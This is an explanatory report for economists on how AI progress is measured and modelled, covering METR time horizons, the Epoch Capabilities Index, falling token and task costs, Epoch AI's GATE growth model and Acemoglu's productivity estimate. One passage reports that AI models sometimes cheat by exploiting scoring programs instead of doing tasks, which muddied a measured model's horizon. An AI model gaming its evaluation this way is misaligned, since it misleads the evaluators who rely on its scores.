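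METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. METR's original doubling time was seven months, though some news reports on the update give it as four.

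An example shows how much the window matters. Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, and an economist wants to know when a successor will reach 167 hours, a working month. The horizon must grow by a factor of 10.4, or 3.38 doublings.

| Reading | Doubling time | Growth a year | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 665 days |
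| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 440 days |
| Later readings in 2026 | about 4 months | 8-fold | 410 days |
| METR's November update, as Faisal relays it | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 370 days |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 300 days |

The fastest and slowest answers differ by a year. The starting point is also uncertain, but an error there changes the result less. If the true horizon were 8 hours instead of 16, the successor would need one more doubling, which would add 89 to 196 days.

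### Why the level is less certain than the trend

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software had penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50 percent horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent. The doubling times in *Time Horizon 1.1* predate the correction, but it should change them little. A 20 percent cut removes only a third of a doubling, out of about eight between the start of 2024 and late 2025, so it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time to about 92 days at most.

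*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) examines other, larger uncertainties, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the tasks. The choice of tasks alone often makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Removing the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over 7, almost entirely because this excluded a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

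Better results can lower the estimated time horizon because of how the curve is fitted. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real results included occasional failures on very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower and raised the estimate at the long end. Reasonable alternative curves lower the 50 percent horizon of recent models by up to 35 percent and can double the 80 percent horizon.

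METR has few long tasks for measuring time horizons. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take 8 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. People had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions. METR believes that four-fifths of its researchers' estimates of task length fall within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the longest ones are probably too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this noise could lower the figure for Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 percent, though METR stresses that this is a rough calculation. In May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR began warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

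Such errors affect growth rates less than they affect the horizons themselves. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because METR would then understate the length of those tasks relative to the easier ones. ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

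An economist can therefore use a METR doubling time with more confidence than the time horizon that goes with it. But the reanalysis does not establish which time window to use, and that choice changes the doubling time by far more than 10 percent.

### What a horizon leaves out

AI models sometimes cheat by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, which makes it harder to define a pass. METR uses software and human reviewers to find runs with cheating, then rescores them. When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's horizon depended on how evaluators counted its cheating, and METR did not consider the figures robust. With a β of 0.6, changing one run in ten at the length of the horizon from a fail to a pass almost doubles the horizon, a gain equal to three or four months of progress by the faster estimates.

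The 50 percent bar has drawn much of the criticism. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that the chart measures 50 percent success, not 90 or 99 percent. METR replies that its 50 and 80 percent horizons show very similar trends, and that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A 50 percent success rate also doesn't mean that a model will succeed if it tries twice. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

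In real work, the growth rate of AI time horizons may also depend on the success rate required. OpenAI has published success rates for the research tasks that its own staff give to AI agents. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of 4 to 8 hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Drawing a curve like METR's through the two success rates at each date gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

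That calculation rests on two points per date and extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those it is based on, but others have found similar values for short tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80 percent horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's real tasks, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at about 9 minutes for Google's. The benchmark trend predicts horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend implied.

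Some of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a problem, like a recent hire or a freelancer, while a specialist who knows the project can be much faster. Naam cites estimates that specialists are up to ten times faster, which would still leave a gap of three to four times. The slow growth is harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rates understate the progress.

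Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can check. AI performance fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole. The November update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

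METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Many occupations could therefore have roughly the same doubling time, even if AI becomes useful in some of them years later than in others. An economist who applies the software horizon to all work will at first overestimate the share of work affected.

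### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI covers more than software. Epoch AI calculates it from the results of many benchmarks, using the values for each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty that best explain the scores. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. OpenAI's version of the index, which follows its own models, has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Anthropic also keeps a version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

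That estimate depends on which AI models are included. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Adding Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. For modeling the wider economy, the public series may be better, because firms cannot buy unreleased AI models. Outsiders also have limited means of checking the internal series, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

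A point on the ECI does not correspond to an economic unit such as an hour, a dollar or a share of tasks. The zero and the size of a point are conventions. Epoch AI could double every score and add ten without changing how the index ranks models or predicts benchmark results, but the annual rise would double to 28 to 30 points.

Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI has a good vertical axis, meaning a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as a degree is on a thermometer. Researchers need such a scale to call progress steady or exponential, or to call a new model a big leap. Benchmark scores are related to capability but not identical to it, so equal gains in score can be unequal gains in capability. If Lewis is right, the claim that Anthropic's models improve 1.9 times as fast as before holds for the index but not necessarily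 for capability. Changing the scale could increase the speed-up or remove it.

Economists can address this by linking the index to a measure that has a unit. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. A rise of 14 points a year is then 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, and OpenAI's 16.4 points give one every 3.7 months. Both are close to the readings of about four months. But the rule is based on models that METR tested, so it has the same problems as the horizon, and nobody has shown that it holds for models beyond the range METR can measure.

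The ECI is only loosely linked to economic value, as tests of real work show. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. An economist therefore cannot infer from a rise in the index how much the affected share has grown without separate evidence on which jobs the better model can do.

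### Price per token and price per task

The rate at which AI gets cheaper can also serve as a speed parameter, because firms in a task-based model use AI or people, whichever costs less. Developers charge by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word, and token prices are public. Researchers usually fix a level of performance, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and measure how fast that lowest price falls.

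Epoch AI found in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price per token for a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a much slower fall of about 5-fold to 10-fold a year for a fixed level of performance. Over three years, a 50-fold annual fall makes the same performance 125,000 times cheaper, compared with 125 times for a 5-fold fall.

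Much of the difference can come from which cost each study measures. *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running a benchmark, which depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used. Reasoning models use many tokens because they write out long chains of steps before they answer. If the price per token falls 50-fold while the number of tokens per answer rises fivefold, the cost of an answer falls only tenfold, which is at the top of MIT FutureTech's range.

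The studies also cover different benchmarks and scores, and Epoch AI's own range shows how much that choice affects the results. Both studies measure how fast an existing capability gets cheaper, not the price of the newest one, which can rise while the price of last year's performance falls sharply. Prices reflect profit margins and competition as well as technology.

The price per token and the cost of doing a task can fall at different rates. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 at a price per token 20 percent below that of GPT-6 Astra. By the company's own figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the new model scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of its predecessor's cost. An index of token prices would therefore have understated the improvement, because the cost of doing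 this test fell by more than two-thirds.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5 percent of the cost per task. But it ran Fable at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at "xhigh", and Fable's score covered 113 of the 122 tasks. Reasoning settings change how many tokens a model uses, so cost per task depends partly on the setting the tester chooses.

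An economic model needs the cost of a completed task, because the gain per task is the fall in the logarithm of that cost. Tokens are only one part of it. If people check each attempt and start again when it fails, and if attempts succeed independently, the average cost is:

cost per completed task = (tokens × price per token + cost of checking) / probability of success

Suppose a worker who earns $60 an hour needs two hours for a task, so it costs $120 without AI. An AI attempt costs $2 in tokens plus $15 for the 15 minutes the worker spends checking it, and half of the attempts succeed. The cost per completed task is then $17 / 0.5 = $34, and the gain per task is ln(120/34) = 1.26.

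| Change | Cost per completed task | Gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | $34.00 | 1.26 |
| Token price falls tenfold | $30.40 | 1.37 |
| Tokens become free | $30.00 | 1.39 |
| Probability of success rises to 80 percent | $21.25 | 1.73 |

In this example, a tenfold fall in token prices lowers the cost by 11 percent. Any further fall has almost no effect, because checking then makes up nearly all of the cost. An economist who used Epoch AI's 50-fold rate directly as the gain per task would therefore greatly overstate the gains. Better reliability matters much more than cheaper tokens. The formula also favors AI, because a model that fails a task every time, as GPT-5 did on a third of the tasks near its horizon, will never complete it no matter how often a worker retries.

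Token prices matter more where AI works for long periods with little supervision. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agents used about $2,400 of computing a day in October 2026, valued at the prices customers pay, up from $1,500 in September. Agents there worked for longer and in larger numbers, so spending rose quickly even though token prices were generally falling. In work like this, tokens can cost about as much as the worker, and a fall in token prices affects which tasks a firm gives to AI.

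Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* builds its index per task, which is closer to what an economist needs. Anyone building such an index must decide how to weight the tasks and how to treat those that AI has only just become able to do, which have no earlier AI price. The natural substitute is what a person charged for the task, but then the price falls suddenly when AI becomes good enough, and the average fall depends on how many tasks become newly possible. An index that leaves out new tasks measures only how fast AI gets cheaper at work it could already do. Task-based models have separate parameters for new capabilities and falling prices, since a new task raises the share of tasks affected and a cheaper one raises the gain per task.

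## How do models turn computing power into automated work?

Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) in March 2025. The model calculates which tasks AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and how much output those tasks produce. In a podcast episode about the model, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) report that its default version puts world economic growth at 23 percent in 2027. The usual rate is about 3 percent.

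In GATE, spending on chips and research raises effective compute. Developers use some of that compute to train larger AI models, which can do more kinds of work, and the rest to run them. The extra work raises world output, and part of the increase pays for more chips and research. A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker, divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. The planner chooses the division that maximizes households' long-run welfare, counting consumption a year away at about 95 percent of its value today.

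### What a dollar of investment buys

The price of effective compute depends on hardware efficiency, H, and software efficiency, S. One dollar of chips performs H operations a year, and each operation is worth S operations run on early 2025 software, so S starts at 1. Epoch AI starts H at 10^18, based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 operations a second and costs about $40,000. Better software improves every chip in use, while better hardware only helps buyers of new chips. About 30 percent of chips wear out or become obsolete each year.

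Buying many chips at once costs more than the list price, because chip factories take about two years to build. If g is the number of chips bought in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, GATE's default settings give an average price of:

price relative to list price = ((1 + 2g)^4 − 1) / 8g

Adding 10 percent to the stock costs 1.3 times the list price, adding 50 percent costs almost four times, and adding 100 percent costs ten times. Epoch AI chose the exponent of 4 by judgement. It uses 2 for ordinary capital and reasoned that the supply of AI chips must be harder to expand.

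### Calibrating the research equations

Software efficiency grows at the rate θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ, where R is yearly research spending. Hardware follows the same rule, with H in place of S and its own θ, φ and budget. The defaults are:

| | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Initial growth, logarithmic | 70% a year | 27.5% a year |
| Initial research budget | $5 billion a year | $100 billion a year |
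| Returns to research | 1.25 | 5.2 |
| φ | 0.32 | 0.0769 |
| λ | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| θ | 0.0307 | 0.192 |

The returns to research are the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. The software figure, 1.25, comes from work on computer vision, chess programs and similar fields, and the hardware figure, 5.2, comes from the price-performance of graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. The parameter φ is the response to research effort divided by these returns. Epoch AI takes 0.4 as the response to the number of researchers, so φ is 0.4/1.25 = 0.32 for software and 0.4/5.2 = 0.0769 for hardware. It then assumes that 1 percent more money buys only 0.35 percent more research labour, so λ, the response to spending, is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14.

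That leaves θ, which follows from the initial growth rate:

software: θ = 0.7 × (5 × 10^9)^(−0.14) = 0.0307

hardware: θ = 0.275 × (10^18)^0.0769 × (10^11)^(−0.14) = 0.192

θ therefore contains no evidence beyond the initial growth rate and the other parameters. The 70 percent rate, a halving of required compute about once a year, is slower than the 8-month halving for language models that Epoch AI cites in the same discussion. Starting from the 8-month figure would raise θ for software by about half, to 0.046.

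The initial rate is also a poor guide to the following decade, because λ measures a response to money while φ comes from a response to researchers. Measured in dollars, the returns are 0.14/0.32 = 0.44 for software and 0.14/0.0769 = 1.8 for hardware. To keep software efficiency growing at 70 percent a year, the research budget would have to grow about fivefold every year. A $5 billion budget would then exceed today's world output within seven years. If the budget stayed at $5 billion, software efficiency would rise about 39-fold in ten years, compared with 1,100-fold at a constant 70 percent. Hardware growth is much easier to sustain, since a budget that grows 16 percent a year keeps it at 27.5 percent.

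Epoch AI limits software efficiency by multiplying its growth rate by 1 − log S / log S_max, where S is current efficiency and S_max is the highest possible. When software is halfway to the limit on a logarithmic scale, growth is halved. The evidence for S_max is three rough arguments. The first compares the compute used to train an image classifier with a theoretical minimum, which leaves room for about ten orders of magnitude of improvement. The second compares compute estimates for AI with the computation a human brain performs while growing up, a gap of about twelve orders. The third is that algorithms have improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014 and another four seem more likely than not. The default S_max is close to the third estimate, and the allowed range is 50-fold to 10^8-fold.

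### From training compute to tasks

GATE ranks all work on a single scale of difficulty, from tasks that computers already do to the hardest thing people are paid for. The share of tasks that AI can do stays at 10 percent until compute passes a starting threshold. It then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

share = 0.10 + 0.90 × (log C − log C_start) / (log T − log C_start)

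C is the compute behind the best AI model, and T, the training requirement, is the compute at which the share reaches 100 percent. By default, T is 10^36.5 operations. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10^25 (10^25.7) effective operations, so full automation was 10.8 orders of magnitude away.

The gap fraction sets how much of that distance AI covers before automation begins. Its default of 0.55 means that the rise from 10 to 100 percent takes up the last 55 percent, or 5.9 orders of magnitude, so C_start is about 10^30.6. Each order of magnitude along the line adds about 15 percentage points to the share. If compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the rise takes about six years. A smaller gap fraction makes automation start later and proceed faster.

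Epoch AI based the gap fraction on forecasts that AI could automate a substantial amount of work within a decade. It estimated that a decade adds five orders of magnitude of compute, which puts the starting threshold near 10^30.5 operations. But five orders in ten years is only about threefold growth a year, slower than most estimates for training compute alone. Effective compute, which also includes better algorithms, grows about twice as fast by many estimates, so the model would reach the threshold after about five years instead of the ten in the forecasts.

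The threshold comes sooner still because GATE lets developers make up for a smaller training run with more compute when they run the model. For example, a model can write many candidate answers and choose the best. At the default settings, 100 times more running compute substitutes for 10 times more training compute, up to a maximum of 100,000 times more running compute, which is equivalent to 2.5 orders of magnitude more training compute.

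| Stage | Compute required | Training run needed, with maximum running compute | Date, if training compute grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new tasks | 10^30.6 | 10^28.1 | Spring 2027 |
| All tasks | 10^36.5 | 10^34.0 | Spring 2033 |

Without this substitution, the dates would be late 2029 and late 2035. The 2.5 orders of magnitude make automation arrive more than two years earlier. They come from studies that find a trade-off of two to six orders in running compute, depending on the task. Full automation therefore comes earlier in GATE than the headline training requirement of 10^36.5 alone would suggest.

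The initial 10 percent also comes from indirect evidence. Epoch AI notes that spending on computing reached about 0.1 percent of world output by the 2000s, which corresponds to 10 percent of tasks in GATE's equations. It also cites an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) that automation changed the task content of production by about 10 percent between 1987 and 2017. The 10 percent therefore has a source, although Benzell says in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* that he has no idea where it comes from. However, it is a latent variable that makes the equations fit computing expenditure, not a count of tasks. It is not comparable with the 14 percent that Korinek and colleagues give as the affected share for 2026, because their figure counts tasks where AI is useful, not tasks that machines can do without people.

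### Where the training requirement comes from

The 10^36.5 figure goes back to *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. To estimate how much computation it would take to train AI that could transform the economy, Cotra compared AI training with natural processes that produced intelligence.

The smallest anchor is the computation a brain does in one human life. In GATE, Epoch AI uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain does about 10^24 operations by age thirty. The largest anchor is the computation evolution needed to produce the brain, which Cotra estimates at about 10^41 operations. Other anchors lie between these two, including several based on the training that a neural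 network about as large as the brain would need. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into one probability distribution.

Epoch AI took both its central value and its range from this distribution. The range is wide because the anchors rest on different assumptions about how efficiently developers can train a machine compared with a child's learning or a species' evolution. By the start of 2025, the largest training runs had used about fifty times the lowest anchor, a human lifetime's computation, and the resulting models could not do all human work. That suggests the requirement exceeds 10^24 with current methods, but it does not show by how much.

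Cotra stated the compute requirement for 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms. If required compute halved every year from 2020 to 2025, the same capability would need one thirty-second as many operations, or 1.5 orders of magnitude fewer. Epoch AI's explanation of the default doesn't mention converting between the two. Omitting the conversion would have a small effect compared with the range, but at tenfold growth a year it would delay full automation in the model by about a year and a half.

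Training runs this large may also be hard to carry out. Epoch AI cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), who found that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 operations. Even if software became a hundred times as efficient, a run of 10^34 effective operations would take 10^32 actual ones, which is above that range. GATE does not limit the size of a single run. It caps the world's total computing at 2 × 10^38 operations a year because of the heat that chips give off, but that cap is too high to matter before full automation.

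### Defaults that Epoch AI prints in two ways

Epoch AI lists GATE's default values in tables and then explains each one in the text. Several values differ between the two.

| Parameter | Value in the table | Value in the text | Value that fits the calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response of software growth to spending, λ | 0.0625 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Initial software research budget | $5 billion | $10 billion in the heading, $5 billion in the explanation | $5 billion |
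| Maximum software efficiency, S_max | 10^4 | 10^5 | Neither can be ruled out |
| Gap fraction | 0.55 | 0.52 in the heading, 0.55 in the explanation | 0.55 |

The calculation of θ settles the first two, because 0.0307 gives 70 percent growth only if λ is 0.14 and the budget is $5 billion. The value 0.0625 is 0.25 × 0.25, the low end of Epoch AI's range, and seems to have been swapped with the default. The hardware table has the same two numbers in the correct places. A user who entered 0.0625 for λ and kept θ at 0.0307 would get initial software growth of 12 percent a year instead of 70.

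The choice between the two values for S_max matters less. If only this limit slowed progress, software efficiency would rise about 135-fold in ten years with S_max at 10^4 and about 190-fold with S_max at 10^5. Similarly, a gap fraction of 0.52 instead of 0.55 would delay the start of automation by about a third of an order of magnitude, or four months at tenfold annual growth.

### From tasks to output

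Once AI can do a task, GATE calculates the number of "digital workers" by dividing the compute that the planner assigns to the task by the compute needed to produce one worker's output. Epoch AI puts this requirement at 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task, based on early software for reading printed characters. For the hardest task, it starts from the brain's 10^15 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year, and raises this to 10^24 because brains are efficient. Requirements for tasks in between rise exponentially with difficulty.

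| Task's place in the order of difficulty | Operations per worker-year | Chips needed for one digital worker, at early-2025 efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10^15.9 | Less than one cent |
| 50 percent | 10^19.5 | About $32 |
| 100 percent | 10^24 | About $1 million |

These figures assume that developers have trained a large enough model. If the largest training run is a tenth of what a task requires, running AI on that task takes a hundred times as much computing power. For the easier half of all work, running AI takes almost no computing power in GATE, so the timing of automation depends on training. GATE does not distinguish office work from physical work. Picking fruit has the same kind of computing requirement as writing a letter, and the model includes no robots. Epoch AI acknowledges that physical tasks may follow different rules and says it lacks good measurements of them.

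GATE then combines all tasks into output with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so tasks that only people can do limit total output. With unlimited AI labour on automated tasks and a fixed capital stock, the effect of automation depends on whether displaced workers can change tasks. If they cannot, output is proportional to 1 / (1 − automated share). Raising the automated share from 10 to 20 percent raises output by about 12 percent, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent doubles output. In the default version, displaced workers move at once to the remaining tasks, and the first increase raises output by 21 percent while the second roughly triples it.

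Automating the last tasks therefore matters far more than automating the first ones. As long as people do part of the work, their scarcity limits output. Once all tasks are automated, the economy can produce labour as it does machinery, and growth depends mainly on how much output the planner reinvests.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks in GATE has weak support. It should measure how easily one task replaces another, but Epoch AI derives it from published estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 that measure how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy. GATE also assumes that the elasticity is the same for every pair of tasks. Benzell objects that an economist would have to say how well trimming a hedge substitutes for driving a bus. Fradkin adds that macroeconomists often make this kind of simplification, but that it matters a great deal here.

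### Two other ways to date full automation

Epoch AI took the idea of the gap from Tom Davidson, who was also at Open Philanthropy. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. His best guess was that training AI to do all of them would require 10^36 operations, about four orders of magnitude more than the 20 percent level. The transition lasts roughly as long as it takes effective compute to grow by that factor, and his median estimate was about three years.

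In GATE, the same rise from 20 to 100 percent automation takes 5.3 orders of magnitude of compute, so a given growth in compute automates work more slowly than in Davidson's model. Davidson's model also lets AI do part of the research on chips and algorithms. In GATE, research depends only on spending, so AI speeds it up only by making the world richer.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity and assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially. They do not use a training requirement from biology. The share of tasks automated at any date depends on how many tasks lie below that maximum. If the complexity of human work has a limit, machines eventually reach it and achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can do every task people can do. Korinek and Suh choose the numbers so that this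 takes 20 years in a baseline scenario and 5 years in an aggressive one. If complexity has no limit and enough tasks are very complex, machines never automate every task, and wages can keep rising.

| | What makes compute or capability grow | How it becomes a share of tasks | What sets the date of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's GATE | Investment chosen by the planner | Straight line in log compute from 10 to 100 percent | Training requirement of 10^36.5, with help from running compute |
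| Davidson | Investment, and AI's own help with research | A gap of about four orders of magnitude between 20 and 100 percent of cognitive tasks | Training requirement of about 10^36 |
| Korinek and Suh | Assumed exponential growth | Distribution of task complexity | Assumed: 5 years, 20 years or never |

Korinek and Suh's 20-year assumption is more transparent than the other two, since a reader can disagree with it without knowing anything about neurons. But it includes no reason for choosing 20 years. GATE and Davidson's model include reasons for their timelines, and a reader can check their compute growth against data every year. Neither includes a way to check the training requirement before AI gets close to it.

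Korinek and Suh also allow for the possibility that full automation never happens. GATE has an optional feature in which the planner gives some probability to automation curves that stop short of 100 percent and invests more cautiously until the evidence rules them out, but the true curve in the simulation still reaches 100 percent. Benzell objects that a model of this kind should allow for the possibility that an AI boom doesn't happen, even if its builders think one is likely.

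### Why the default version predicts a boom

The boom in 2027 depends as much on how much the planner invests as on the speed of AI. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* finds that the planner's best choice for 2025 is to invest $25 trillion in AI. That is nearly a quarter of world output, while the world's total saving is about 27 percent of output. The post compares this with the $500 billion promised for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, which is one-fiftieth as much. It explains that the planner invests so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which AI would capture if it could do all work. Epoch AI took the result as a sign that the world may be investing far too little in AI.

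That reading depends on the planner, who knows when automation will arrive, counts every benefit to everyone, and can direct a quarter of world output to chips. Companies can do none of this. The path with 23 percent growth in 2027 therefore starts from a level of spending in 2025 that did not occur. Even with perfect knowledge, rapid expansion is so expensive that, at high rates of investment, sixteen times as much spending buys only about twice as many chips.

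Epoch AI built an optional correction for this problem, called the R&D wedge, which lowers research spending. By default, the planner treats only an eighth of each research dollar as effective, as a company might if competitors copied most of its discoveries. But the planner still coordinates the world's investment in chips, and GATE has no market prices, wages or interest rates to compare with real ones.

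Benzell and Fradkin put the probability of 23 percent growth in world output in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell commented on the model while Epoch AI was building it, and says Epoch AI did not fully address his comments. He mainly argues that growth this fast would require huge gains within two years in nearly every kind of work, including mining by hand and low-paid cleaning. Fradkin adds that AI cannot quickly speed up housing, politics or clinical trials.

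When Fradkin lowered the gap fraction from 0.55 to 0.40, the jump in growth moved from 2027 to 2028 and full automation came slightly later. The delay makes sense, because the lower fraction moves the start of automation from 10^30.6 operations to 10^32.2. Fradkin concluded that nobody has any idea what this parameter should be, and that a model so sensitive to it deserves suspicion. Benzell tried the most pessimistic settings the online version accepted and still got growth of 10 percent in 2030.

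Some of their criticisms apply less well. They describe the automation curve as a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) and discuss where its bend should lie, but the default curve is a straight line between two flat sections. Benzell suggests dividing training compute by five, because five leading companies duplicate one another's training runs. He suspects this would delay the results by only a year, which is consistent with the arithmetic, since dividing by five removes 0.7 orders of magnitude, or about eight months of growth at tenfold a year.

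Their deeper objection is to how GATE converts compute into automated tasks. Fradkin accepts that the compute in GATE could be enough for full automation, but doubts that having it guarantees full automation. Developers might still need to find the right method, and firms might still need time to reorganise. He gives the podcast's own transcript as an example of how little automating a task can do for output. Software now produces the transcript almost unaided, but without the software the hosts would probably have published no transcript, so automating the task freed no worker to do something else.

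Both hosts thought parts of the model were worth keeping. Benzell said he had not seen other economics papers that carefully examined the difference between training compute, which adds new tasks, and running compute, which adds workers. He also thought that dividing running compute by the amount each task requires was the best way of counting AI workers he had seen.

In its documentation, Epoch AI describes GATE's results, including the 23 percent, as conditional forecasts that depend on the chosen equations and parameter values, rather than as its own forecasts. It considers the numbers much less reliable than the general patterns. It also warns that the program may fail to find the planner's best choice for some settings, and advises users to check whether a surprising result holds when they change a parameter slightly.

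GATE's known omissions bias its results in both directions. The model leaves out shortages of training data, which could slow automation, and it keeps the number of tasks fixed, although new kinds of human work might appear. It also holds total factor productivity constant, so AI never helps scientists discover better medicines or materials. Epoch AI thinks this last omission could make GATE too conservative, because many economists expect AI's effect on research to be among its most important effects.

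## How do task-based models set the pace of AI?

GATE derives the share of work that AI can do from computing power. Most task-based models instead use chosen values for the affected share, the diffusion share and the gain per task, and a chosen date at which those values apply.

### Acemoglu's four numbers

In the published version of his article, Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise TFP by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. He multiplies the labour share, the affected share, the diffusion share and the gain per task:

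0.535 × 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 = 0.0066

The affected share of 20 percent comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-4 rate 19,265 work tasks from O*NET, a catalogue of US occupations. GPT-4 estimated what fraction of each task's activities AI could do, including with software that people might later build on language models. Acemoglu treats a task as unaffected if that fraction is half or less. He then groups the remaining tasks into occupations and weights each occupation by its total wages.

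The diffusion share of 23 percent comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who estimated that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of the tasks exposed to computer vision, software that interprets images. Acemoglu applies the figure to all AI. He concedes that this is a significant step, but he had no other source.

The gain per task is the average of the results from two experiments. In Noy and Zhang (2023), office workers with ChatGPT finished short writing tasks, such as press releases, 40 percent faster. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023), customer-service staff resolved problems about 14 percent faster with a tool that suggested replies. In a third experiment, by Peng and colleagues (2023), programmers with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished 55.8 percent faster. Acemoglu left it out because the task was unusually well suited to the tool. Including it would raise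 the TFP gain to 0.89 percent.

These experiments measure savings in labour, which is only part of a task's cost, so Acemoglu multiplies by 0.535, the labour share in the industries where the affected tasks occur. The early version that Marginal Revolution discussed had a slightly higher total, 0.71 percent, because it used a higher labour share. Aghion and Bunel (2024), who worked from the early version in *AI and Growth*, give that share as 0.57, which produces 0.71 percent when the other inputs stay the same.

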